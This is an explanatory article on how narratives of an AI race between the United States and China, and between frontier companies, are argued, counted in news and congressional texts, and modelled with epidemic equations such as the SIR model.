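# How race narratives about AI spread and shape company and government decisions

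## What race narratives about AI say

Since the late 2010s, politicians, executives and journalists, especially in the United States, have described the development of artificial intelligence as a race. The competitors are usually the United States and China, but sometimes the companies that build the leading AI systems. The prize ranges from a share of the software market to control of the world. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a narrative that the race is already under way has taken hold in the United States.

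A narrative here means a causal story in which A leads to B, so somebody ought to do C. "If China builds the most powerful AI first, it will dictate terms to everyone else, so America cannot afford to slow down" is a narrative. "AI and China" is only a topic, because it makes no claim that anyone could agree or disagree with. A frame is a way of presenting a subject, such as "AI as competition". A journalist can use that frame, for example by ranking countries by the number of models they released, without saying what happens to the country that comes last.

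Some race narratives are slogans. At the Irish Open on 13 September 2026, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Listeners have to decide for themselves what winning means and what it would bring. One will think of missiles and another of share prices. This vagueness probably helps the slogan spread, but it makes the slogan poor evidence of any particular belief.

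A race narrative is a widely repeated causal story in which AI development is a contest between countries or companies, and losing has a stated consequence. That consequence gives people a reason to act, but it is hard for software to detect. Counting how often a large body of text frames AI as a competition therefore doesn't measure how often the full narrative appears.

Three versions of the story circulate: arms-race, winner-take-all and inevitability. Speakers often run them together.

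### The arms-race version

In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. The advertisement read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

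The argument in a race narrative goes roughly as follows. AI has military as well as civilian uses, so a country with better AI will have better weapons and intelligence. A rival state has noticed this and is investing. A country that falls behind may be unable to deter the rival and have no time to catch up, so its government should get ahead and stay ahead. In this story, only relative position matters, so even excellent AI is not enough if the rival's is better.

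Some of the case for the idea of an AI cold war is hard to dispute. In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications along with major policy documents and collected the arguments that defenders of the idea give. Most AI innovations have both civilian and military uses, governments find software harder to confine within borders than missiles, and states and defence contractors have invested substantial sums in military AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz warned in 2018 that the United States could lose its lead by taking it for granted, as the Royal Navy did with the aircraft carrier.

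People who accept the race narrative usually conclude that their country should speed up AI development by keeping rules light. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents his remark as typical of how American policymakers use the race narrative.

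The other policy is to slow the rival down by limiting its access to chips. Companies train AI models on specialised processors, whose total calculating capacity is called computing power, or compute. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls compute "the most important ingredient" in building the most capable models. Export controls require a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries. In race narratives, the goods are mainly advanced AI chips and the country is mainly China. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds several proposals that treat chips much as an earlier generation treated uranium and plutonium, as the physical input that governments can control.

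### The winner-take-all version

In race narratives about AI, whoever reaches the finish line first gains a lasting and decisive advantage. The finish line is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary, which would matter in deciding who had won. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as matching the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity, but a paper the two wrote with Rendall a year later requires only most tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose forecasts were reportedly read in Washington, wrote in June 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

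Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it from four assumptions:

1. Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control over everyone else.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing, or probably will.

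Race narratives depend mostly on the claim that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. The argument is that AGI would automate most or all labour, that large groups of AGI systems working together would greatly speed up economic and technological progress, and that a big enough lead in this progress would bring military superiority. Many people add that even a short lead might be enough because of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI research, which in turn yields better AI. Without a decisive advantage, there would be much less reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody races over GDP, because growth has no end point and a country that comes second can catch up.

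Race narratives also present the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The first number in each cell is our payoff and the second is the rival's. The numbers show only how each side ranks the outcomes.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The argument for racing has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, our payoff is 4 if we race and 3 if we hold back. If the rival races, our payoff is 2 if we race and 0 if we hold back. Racing is better for us in either case, and the rival reasons the same way, so both sides race and get 2 when both could have had 3. On this reasoning, a government should remove whatever slows its own developers and obstruct the other side's. The strongest version of this policy is a state programme.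 In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project, with AGI as its goal.

The conclusion depends on the value of 4 assigned to racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises the chance of catastrophe for the winner too, since a hurried developer may lose control of its own system and a frightened rival may attack before the race is over. If those dangers push the value of racing alone below 3, each side does best to race when its rival races and to hold back when its rival holds back. Each side's choice then depends heavily on what it believes the other is doing.

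### The inevitability version

In this version of the race narrative, restraint changes who builds powerful AI but doesn't prevent it from being built. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". He argues that building it takes little more than the right combination of data and raw computation, and that it has so much economic and military value that somebody will always want to build it. If one company abstains, he writes, others will build it "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies abstains, he argues, authoritarian countries will carry on, and nobody has the means to enforce a worldwide halt.

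The claim that advanced AI is inevitable implies that a pause is pointless. It also gives companies a convenient reason to build the technology themselves before someone less careful does. Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of manifestos by technology executives, rejects the premise. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that technologies develop where the money is and that regulation changes where the money is.

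### Where the versions collide

People who say AI will arrive on the same date whatever anyone does often also support denying chips to China. These views conflict, because denying chips is an attempt to slow development. In the next paragraph of his essay, Amodei proposes slowing the autocracies "for a few years" by withholding chips and the equipment for making them, so that democracies can use the time gained to build more carefully.

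The two passages are consistent if "inevitable" describes only the eventual arrival of powerful AI, while its date and the order in which countries get it remain open to influence. That position is coherent but much weaker. If a delay of a few years is possible and worth having, the case against slowing down at home has to rest on the drawbacks of slowing and the difficulty of enforcing it, not on inevitability. By September, Amodei had moved considerably closer to supporting a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern the technology.

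The claim that AI development is inevitable also conflicts, less obviously, with the claim that the winner takes all. If others can build the same thing nearly as fast, finishing first may not bring a lasting advantage. Someone who holds both claims has to assume that an intelligence explosion, or something like it, would turn a lead of months into a permanent one.

The arms-race and winner-take-all versions also have different implications for treaties. In an arms race, both rivals can be safe with fewer weapons. Amodei's September plan cited the Cold War agreements that capped the number of missiles as a precedent, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If the first to arrive takes everything, a treaty is much riskier, because a rival who cheats and gets there first faces no consequences.

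### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Hatz finds that scholars who study AI competition tend to agree that it is not, as a whole, an arms race, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy rather than a specific weapon. Using a model to find a new drug, for example, does not make other countries less secure the way adding missiles does. Most of these scholars accept that an arms race in military applications can occur within the wider competition.

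Some researchers therefore prefer the term "technology race". A 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, combines features of patent races, such as uncertainty and an advantage for the first mover, with the security dilemma of nuclear arms races, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. In this model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The race is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched.

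The choice of noun also matters politically. "AI race" and "AI competition" can describe ordinary commercial rivalry, but He and Heeks argue that "arms race" and "cold war" securitise the subject by presenting the other state as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures.

The scholars' objection to the term "arms race" is much weaker if AGI really would bring a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they are willing to speak of an arms race over superintelligence, since the mere possibility that the first state to reach it could take over the world might be enough to start one. The term fits office software and drug discovery badly, but it would fit a machine that could disarm an opponent fairly well. The disagreement over the term is therefore largely about how powerful AI will become.

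### Two contests under one name

"The AI race" can mean a contest between states, chiefly the United States and China, or between the companies that build the most capable AI models ("frontier companies"), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) dismisses much of the contest between states as fiction and places the real race to AGI among companies based mostly in the United States. China's aims have to be established from evidence, but few people doubt that the companies are competing. Karpf describes a handful of them as racing outright for market share and investors' money.

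The race between companies and the race between countries also have different remedies. A government can bind all the companies in its territory with one law, and Amodei's January essay proposed handling the race between companies within democracies this way, through industry standards and regulation. No comparable authority governs both the United States and China. Companies can also bind themselves, at least on paper, through safety commitments, which are published promises to test, protect, delay or withhold models under stated conditions. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that his company would follow, ABC News reported. The same article lists domestic and global competition as separate obstacles to slowing down. That distinction is right, because a company may abandon such a promise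 under pressure from a domestic competitor, even without competition from China.

The contest between companies and the contest between countries are easy to confuse in argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed particular rules, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, by saying that they would damage America's chances against China. That may be true, but a company mainly worried about its domestic competitors would say the same, and those who promote the race narrative are often firms that stand to gain from it.

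### Cause or accompaniment

Race narratives may change what governments and companies decide, or they may only accompany decisions that would have been made anyway. Neorealists, who explain state behaviour by the distribution of power, see the turn to rivalry as the result of China's rise. On their account, officials restrict chips because China has become stronger, and talk of a race to explain the restrictions afterwards.

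In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) reconstruct the AI narratives of the United States, China and the European Union from government documents. They argue that such narratives are central to the meaning AI takes on in international politics. The American and Chinese documents point towards an intensifying race, while the European Union appears more as a bystander that hopes to lead on norms and standards. This pattern does not settle how much narratives matter, since a power might well emphasize standards because it has few frontier companies of its own.

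The two answers can also both be right at different times. When each government does best by copying the other, it acts on what it believes its rival is doing. If the American government wrongly believes that China is racing, it will race too, China will respond by racing, and the story will become true. A real rivalry today is therefore weak evidence that the rivalry existed before the story.

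## Counting race narratives in text

To judge whether race narratives changed a decision, researchers need to know how common those narratives were, and when. A narrative that spread only after a government acted can't be the reason it acted. Researchers therefore take a corpus, meaning a large collection of texts, and work out what share of its texts on AI contain a race narrative. The hard part is deciding which texts count as being about AI and which of those contain the narrative.

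### How a count works

The choice of texts determines whose statements a researcher measures. Newspapers show what general readers see, and the Congressional Record shows what American lawmakers say. Earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which executives take questions from investment analysts, show what companies tell investors. A race narrative can be common in one of these sources and rare in another.

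The researcher then has to find the texts about AI, and a keyword search is not enough. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles from January 2022 to September 2024 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The search returned 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. They then tested four automatic filters against 100 articles that people had labelled by hand. The best filter used a language model to list each article's three central topics and kept the article only if AI was among them. This left 8,924 articles, fewer than one in five.

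Researchers then need a way to recognise the narrative. The simplest is a keyword rule, which a computer can apply to millions of articles. A more careful method uses a codebook, a set of written instructions for human readers or, lately, language models. For *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work, human coders kept revising the codebook as they met difficult cases in different countries and languages. They separated whether a speaker sees AI as a threat or an opportunity from what the speaker wants done about it. The language model that applied the codebook had to keep the passage behind each label so that people could check it.

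A codebook for race narratives would need a similar split, with one question for the contest and another for the consequence of losing it.

Researchers need to compare any method's results with the judgement of human readers, using two measures. Precision is the proportion of hits that are genuine, and recall is the proportion of genuine cases that the method finds. A rule that counted every article containing the word "China" as race talk would have high recall but very low precision.

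Finally, the researcher divides the hits by all the texts on AI from the same period and plots this share over time. Otherwise, any surge in writing about AI will look like a surge in race talk.

### The Georgetown studies

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an early count, *Mainframes*, in August 2020. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for the "AI competition" frame, in which governments, companies or others race one another to develop AI.

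They also recorded whether each writer or speaker used the frame to argue for a change in policy or spending (motivation), to describe how the world is (explanation), or to attack the frame itself (critique). Explanation was the most common use, though the proportion of motivation and critique grew. Both were more common in Defense One, which prints opinion and analysis alongside news, than in Reuters. The number of articles with the frame rose over the period, but its share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

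A year later the same team went much wider. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million English-language articles from 325 news sources in the LexisNexis database, covering 2012 to 2020. They found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. Of these, 3,207 (2.6%) used at least one of four frames:

- competition, with 1,702 occurrences
- a "world without work", in which machines take people's jobs, with 688
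- an "economic gold rush", in which AI creates enormous wealth, with 670
- "killer robots", meaning weapons that choose their own targets, with 480

The occurrences add up to more than 3,207 because an article with two frames counted twice.

The competition frame appeared 728 times in 2020, 43% of its nine-year total, so a chart of raw counts shows a sharp jump that year. Imbrie and colleagues also report that those occurrences made up 1.3% of the year's AI articles. That implies about 56,000 AI articles in 2020 (728 / 0.013), and subtracting this from the nine-year total of AI articles gives the number for the other years combined.

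| Period | Competition frame | Articles mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2019 | 974 | about 69,600 | about 1.4% |
| 2020 | 728 | about 56,000 | 1.3% |
| 2012–2020 | 1,702 | 125,567 | about 1.4% |

2020 had about 45% of the AI articles and 43% of the competition frames. Journalists and publicists wrote far more about AI that year, but they used competition frames at about the same rate as before. That rate had peaked in 2015, as in the earlier study, then dropped and levelled out.

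Raw counts still matter for some purposes. Someone reading the news would have seen the race frame many more times in 2020 than in 2014, whatever its share of coverage. If stories spread by exposure, as the epidemic models in the next section assume, the number of encounters may matter more than the share.

Imbrie and colleagues suggested that outlets for general readers had "converged" around the competition frame, but their own figures give this little support. The frame was the most common of the four, with about as many occurrences in 2020 as the other three combined. However, its share had peaked earlier and then stayed level, which is weak evidence of growing agreement. The ranking also depends on the search rules, which were not equally strict. A competition term counted only if it appeared near a mention of AI, while "killer robots" counted anywhere in the article.

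### What the keyword rule counted

To find the competition frame, a computer searched for mentions of AI within 20 characters (three or four English words) of terms such as "arms race", "battle", "competition", "conflict", "rivalry" or "Sputnik". This search matches "the AI arms race with China", but it also matches the 2019 *Foreign Policy* headline "Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race", where the two terms are ten characters apart. It misses "the rivalry over who will first build powerful artificial intelligence", because 36 characters separate "rivalry" from "artificial".

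The word "competition" is the biggest worry because it can also refer to ordinary business rivalry or a student contest to build the best chatbot. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 occurrences, or 22%. With PRWeb and Business Wire, two similar services, the figure is 509, or 30%. AI companies also made up 36% of the organisations mentioned in the competition articles, against 17% for the US government, although a bare reference to "China" probably did not count as an organisation. Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that the frame covers both business and geopolitical competition, and they suggest that later researchers separate the two. They report no check of how many hits were false, so the amount of ordinary business rivalry in the total is unknown.

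Press releases probably lowered the share. PR Newswire published about 35,000 AI articles, 28% of the total, and its 380 occurrences amount to a rate of 1.1%. The rate was about 1.5% for all other outlets combined, and around 3% for *The New York Times* and *Forbes*. The overall share depends heavily on the mix of outlets. If press releases about AI multiplied faster than journalism did, the share could have stayed flat while newspapers increasingly used race narratives. The published figures by outlet cover all nine years together, so they can't show whether this happened.

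The mix also lacks *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, which LexisNexis did not carry. The *Journal* ran a story headlined "The New Arms Race in AI" in 2018.

To check for missed articles, Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 AI articles and found six that should have counted under one of the four frames but did not. At that rate (2.4%), the search would have missed about 3,000 of all 125,567 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found, so its recall would be only about half. Imbrie and colleagues treat six as a small number, but it is small only relative to the sample. Because the sample is small, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,000.

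Precision and recall together allow a correction:

true count ≈ hits × precision ÷ recall

If 60% of the 1,702 competition hits were genuine and the search found half of all genuine cases, the true count would be 1,702 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or about 2,040. The 60% is only an illustration, since no measured figure is available.

If a keyword list's precision and recall stay the same from year to year, its counts get the level wrong but the trend right, which is why researchers often trust the trend more than the level. But vocabulary changes, and a list built around "Sputnik" and "arms race" could miss people who now tell a race story by calling for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

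The share depends just as much on which articles are counted as AI articles. Imbrie and colleagues counted every article that mentioned AI, including advertisements and passing references. If only 18.5% of their articles were really about AI, the proportion Piper and Pearman kept, and all the competition hits were among them, the share would rise from 1.4% to more than 7%. Neither figure is the correct one, and a percentage of race talk means little without the definition of an AI article used to calculate it.

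### Tools that go beyond keywords

A topic model groups words that tend to occur together into topics, without needing a word list, and estimates how much of each topic a document contains. People then read the groups and name them. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, applied one to 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language news articles and chose 20 topics for each language. Competition between the United States and China appeared as a theme only in the English articles.

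That contrast is useful, but a topic model can find only that words like "China", "chips" and "lead" tend to appear together. It can't distinguish an article claiming that China will dominate the world from one mocking the claim. The sample also can't show a trend in the amount of coverage, because Paganoni and Becerra took up to 100 articles per outlet, so the number of articles reflects that limit rather than how much the outlets wrote.

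Other tools work on sentences. *RELATIO* (2021) introduced a program of the same name that reduces a sentence to an agent, a verb and a patient (the thing acted on), as in "ECB raise interest rate". Ash and colleagues ran it on speeches in the US Congress from 1994 to 2015 and plotted individual statements over time. Statements about the threat from Saddam Hussein spiked in 2002, as the Bush administration sought authorisation for war. The spike shows that the method picks up real events, but it doesn't show whether the story moved Congress or officials used it to win support for a decision they had already made.

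Reducing sentences to who does what loses the causal link in a race narrative. "America must win the AI race, because otherwise China will write the rules" would become something like "America win race" and "China write rules". *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) takes a related approach, in which software labels the kind of situation each sentence about AI describes. It uses the labels to study talk of danger and descriptions of AI as a person, but not talk of a race.

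A narrative can be easy to find in text but of little use for predicting what people do. For *Can LLMs Learn Macroeconomic Narratives from Social Media?*, Gueta, Feder and colleagues (2024) collected 2.4 million tweets from 2007 to 2020. The text-analysis tool RELATIO found sensible narratives in them, such as Greece's debt crisis, which peaked in 2015. But adding the tweets' mood to a forecast of whether a key US interest rate would rise or fall the next day raised accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.9%.

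### How well language models do

Large language models can look for the causal link directly. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (Schmidt, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports perhaps the most demanding test of this, on inflation stories. It defines a narrative as one event causing another, for example "increasing money supply causes prices for real estate go up". Three trained experts separately marked every such narrative in 100 short excerpts from *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*. They then discussed each one and kept only those on which all three agreed, which gave a reference set of 291 narratives.

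The researchers used 20 excerpts to develop their instructions and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the other 80. The model's accuracy against the reference set was 44%, compared with 67%, 72% and 74% for the experts working alone.

The experts' scores may be the more important result. The experts knew the definition, had practised with it and had helped to write the final answers, yet each of them still departed from those answers in at least a quarter of cases. Working alone, they found between 2.2 and 2.4 narratives per excerpt, while the agreed set had 2.9. Newer models would very likely do better than GPT-4o, but careful readers would still disagree about whether a passage contains a causal story at all, and that disagreement affects any count of race narratives.

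GPT-4o's counts also varied too little from excerpt to excerpt. It found 2.3 narratives per excerpt on average, much like the experts, but it found at least one in each of the four excerpts that contained none, and too few in excerpts that contained many. A model with this bias would overcount race narratives in quiet years and undercount them in heated ones. The resulting curve would be too flat, and someone might mistake it for evidence that the narrative had never surged.

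Sorting texts into ready-made categories is easier than extracting stories from scratch. Schmidt and colleagues cite work by Mellon and colleagues in which language models agreed with experts on 95% of British election statements. Geopolitical frames are harder to classify. In *How Diplomacy Reshapes Online Discourse* (2026), human readers sorted 500 Reddit posts about North Korea, China, Iran and Russia by frame, with a reliability of about 80% to 84% depending on the frame. A language model labelled 17 reports of summits and negotiations as neutral when the human consensus was diplomacy. A model that made the same mistake with AI would miss plainly worded news reports about a race and count the dramatic ones.

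The results also depend on which model is used. Piper and Pearman asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to give the moral of each article in a few keywords. Human readers found the keywords at least moderately relevant for 96% of articles with GPT-4o and 82% with Gemini, yet the two models' rankings of the most common keywords overlapped only slightly.

Shared categories would at least make studies comparable. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, offers 49 standard types of metaphor for AI policy texts, drawn from a database of 685 metaphors and checked against 82 earlier studies. Using language models to apply these types to large collections of text is still a proposal.

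### Counts since 2020

No published series appears to continue the Georgetown count beyond 2020. The count therefore predates ChatGPT, the American chip controls of October 2022, and nearly everything else people now associate with the AI race. Race talk may well have soared since then, but claims that it has are based on impressions.

For news, the closest substitute for a count of race narratives is Piper and Pearman's study of the morals in articles. North American articles stressed risk, greed and scepticism more than articles from other regions did, and "competitiveness" less. This is mildly surprising if one sees the AI race as an American preoccupation, but a moral about competitiveness could equally concern a firm or a school system.

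They also compared the AI articles with 1,000 articles from each region that were not about AI, and found that North American news was more negative on both. After they adjusted for this overall negativity, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. Any future count of race narratives should include a similar comparison, to show whether American newspapers describe AI as a contest with China more often than they do steel or solar panels, or describe everything involving China that way.

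Congress keeps a searchable public record of its debates, but nobody seems to have counted mentions of an AI race in it either. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* tracked mentions of AI itself. In the Congress that sat from January 2019 to January 2021, 173 pieces of legislation dealt with AI or mentioned it, and the total across legislation and official reports was more than triple that of the previous Congress. The search covered only the full phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would miss a bill that said only "AI".

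Close reading fills part of the gap. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024, meaning that researchers read the texts and grouped recurring ideas. One theme is "AI nationalism", in which senators and company witnesses appealed to an American way of regulating, in contrast to a Chinese one. This kind of analysis shows that an idea was present and how speakers used it, but not how often it came up.

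Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained in January 2026 that talk of winning the AI race with China had become "commonplace" and asked what strategy lay behind it, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). A bare count of the phrase would mislead, because a keyword search would group together mentions that support different policies. The same article reports that Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, invoked the race while advocating more coal production to power data centres, and that Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, invoked it to demand tighter limits on chip sales to China.

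Companies offer the richest material for counting race narratives. *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"* (Butters, 2026), from the data firm FactSet, reports that 337 earnings calls by S&P 500 companies mentioned "AI" between 15 March and 11 June 2026, compared with a ten-year average of 103. Nobody seems to have published how many of those calls described AI as a race. Economists at the San Francisco Fed (2026) have measured how positively executives talk about AI on earnings calls, and the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) uses about 490,000 transcripts from 2000 to 2025 to study talk of productivity. Researchers could already apply a codebook for race narratives to the same transcripts.

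A count of mentions of an AI bubble suggests what a count of race narratives might find. According to *Talk of an AI bubble is exploding on earnings calls*, the phrase "AI bubble" turned up 42 times in calls and investor transcripts in the last quarter of 2025, after appearing in five transcripts the quarter before. Some of those mentions were denials. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for example, brought up the bubble to reject it. CSET's 2020 labels of motivation, explanation and critique would be just as useful here. In annual reports, "race" often means rivalry between firms, so a high count there would mostly reflect that rivalry. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reports that many companies, especially the largest technology firms, list among their risks the heavy and uncertain investment they need to stay ahead in the AI race.

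The gap is widest for Chinese sources. Piper and Pearman's Chinese outlets publish in English, presumably for foreign readers, and a comparison of American and Chinese texts about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, discussed later, covers only one episode. No count of race narratives over time in Chinese-language news or official documents seems to be available. Translating the Georgetown rule would not solve this. Twenty characters can hold a whole sentence in Chinese but only a short phrase in English, so the rule would count far looser connections as hits and make Chinese writers look more preoccupied with the race than they are.

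## Modelling how a narrative spreads

Counts of race narratives rise and fall over the years. To explain such patterns, economists have borrowed equations from the study of disease. If a story spreads from person to person as an infection does, it can become common because people like retelling it, whether or not it is true. Race narratives might therefore spread through Washington or Silicon Valley for reasons that have little to do with how fast China is actually advancing in AI.

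### Stories as epidemics

The Yale economist Robert Shiller proposed this approach in a presidential address to the American Economic Association, published as *Narrative Economics* (2017). He defines a narrative as a simple story or explanation that people like to bring up because it stirs others' emotions or seems to serve their own interests. In his theory, such stories help cause booms and recessions because people who believe them spend, hire and invest differently.

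One of Shiller's examples is the American depression of 1920–21. Retail prices doubled between 1913 and 1920, and many Americans blamed "profiteers". Many also believed that prices would drop back to their 1913 level, so they had good reason to put off buying a house or a car. Shiller suggests that enough people waited to help bring on the depression, in which prices did fall. He offers this only as a partial explanation and admits that stories can also result from economic events.

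An epidemic model assumes that what people pass on stays recognisably the same, but stories often change. *Narratives in economics* (Roos and Reccius, 2022) criticises economists for using the word "narrative" loosely. One of its examples is Shiller's later work, which treats "sustainability" as the sign of a narrative that leads people to spend less. The paper objects that the popular idea of sustainability in the United States is green growth, which calls for more investment. Talk of an AI race raises the same problem, since members of Congress use it to support quite different policies.

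### The SIR model

The model that Shiller borrowed dates from 1927, when Kermack and McKendrick published a mathematical theory of epidemics. It divides a population of fixed size N into three groups. S is the number of susceptible people, who have not yet taken up the story. I is the number of infectives, who are telling it. R is the number of recovered people, who have stopped telling it and will not start again. Three equations describe how these numbers change over time:

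- dS/dt = −cSI. The product SI is the number of possible pairs of one teller and one listener. The contagion rate c is the chance, per period, that any given pair produces a new teller, who then leaves the susceptible group.
- dI/dt = cSI − rI. The tellers gain those converts and lose a fraction r of their own number each period, as people forget the story or get bored with it. This fraction is the recovery rate.
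- dR/dt = rI. Everyone who stops telling the story joins the recovered.

Shiller's example has N = 100, one initial teller, c = 0.005 and r = 0.05. At the start there are 99 listeners, so the number of tellers grows by 0.005 × 99 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.445 per period. A teller keeps telling the story for 20 periods on average (1/r) and would convince about 10 people in that time if the number of listeners stayed at 99.

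But listeners run out, and growth stops when cS has fallen to r, with only 10 listeners left. At that point about 67 people are telling the story. After that, tellers drop out faster than they recruit new ones, and their number falls back towards zero. Plotted over time, the number of tellers forms a hump with a long tail on the right.

The story fades even though nobody has refuted it and c and r have not changed. A decline in talk about an AI race would therefore be poor evidence that people had stopped believing the story.

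### How far a story gets

The equations also give the total number of people a story ever reaches. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −(c/r)S, which means that the number of susceptible people shrinks exponentially as the number of recovered people grows:

S = (N − I₀)e^(−(c/r)R)

Here I₀ is the number of initial tellers. When the epidemic is over there are no tellers left, so S = N − R, and R is now the number of people ever reached. Rearranging gives:

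c/r = (1/R) ln((N − I₀)/(N − R))

For example, if I₀ = 1, a story reaches 80 people out of 100 when the ratio is 0.02. The logarithm of 99/20 is 1.60, and dividing it by R = 80 gives this ratio.

| c/r | Listeners the first teller convinces, on average | People ever reached, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.99 | 13 to 14 |
| 0.014 | 1.39 | about 53 |
| 0.020 | 1.98 | about 80 |
| 0.040 | 3.96 | about 98 |
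| 0.100 | 9.90 | nearly 100 |

Between the top two rows, the ratio rises by 40% and the reach roughly quadruples. At 0.010, each teller recruits slightly less than one new teller on average, so the story slowly dies out. At 0.014, each early teller recruits more than one, so the number of tellers grows until new listeners become scarce. Further down the table, extra appeal adds much less reach, because most people have already taken up the story. Shiller defines "going viral" as reaching more than half the population, which in this example takes a ratio of about 0.014.

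Slightly catchier wording can therefore decide whether a story takes off, as can anything that makes people tire of it more slowly, because only the ratio of c to r affects its final reach. If c and r both double, the story reaches the same number of people in half the time. Shiller mentions research suggesting that the internet has raised both constants, so stories might now spread faster without reaching more people.

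A story also reaches more people if it starts with more tellers. With c/r at 0.010, it reaches about 39 people if it starts with ten tellers, compared with 13 or 14 if it starts with one. A campaign with enough spokespeople can partly make up for a story that spreads poorly.

These are averages, and chance matters a lot while a story has only a few tellers. In the standard random version of the model, a story whose first teller convinces two others on average still has about a 50% chance of dying out early. Some stories that failed were probably as good as those that spread.

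### Stories that come back

In the SIR model, a story that has died out does not spread again. But race narratives seem to return, for example after China announced in 2017 that it planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, and after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025.

One variant, called SIRS, lets recovered people become susceptible again. It adds a term sR to the first equation and subtracts it from the third, where s is the rate at which recovered people become open to the story again. If s is 0.01 and the other constants are as in Shiller's example, the number of tellers peaks, falls and eventually settles at 15 out of 100, with 10 people susceptible and 75 recovered. At that point, 0.75 people drop the story in each period and 0.75 become open to it again. The Georgetown count has roughly this shape, with a peak in 2015 and then a level stretch, although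 so few yearly points would also fit many other curves.

SIRS explains why a story might never quite disappear, but not why it would suddenly spread faster in a particular week. To model that, modellers add a source outside the population, such as television or the front page, by including a term μS in the flow of new tellers. Here μ is the chance per period that a susceptible person takes up the story directly from the outside source. Raising μ for a day or two represents a news event.

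No published study appears to have fitted an epidemic model to a race narrative about AI. The closest is *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026), which fits a model with an outside source to posts about DeepSeek on the social network Bluesky in January and February 2025. The researchers divided users into 17 groups, such as economists, AI researchers and activists for or against AI, and mapped who followed whom. Users counted as infective for a day after any post containing "DeepSeek". The researchers estimated the direct effect of the news from users who followed no infective users at the time, and attributed whatever that effect did not explain to spread through the network.

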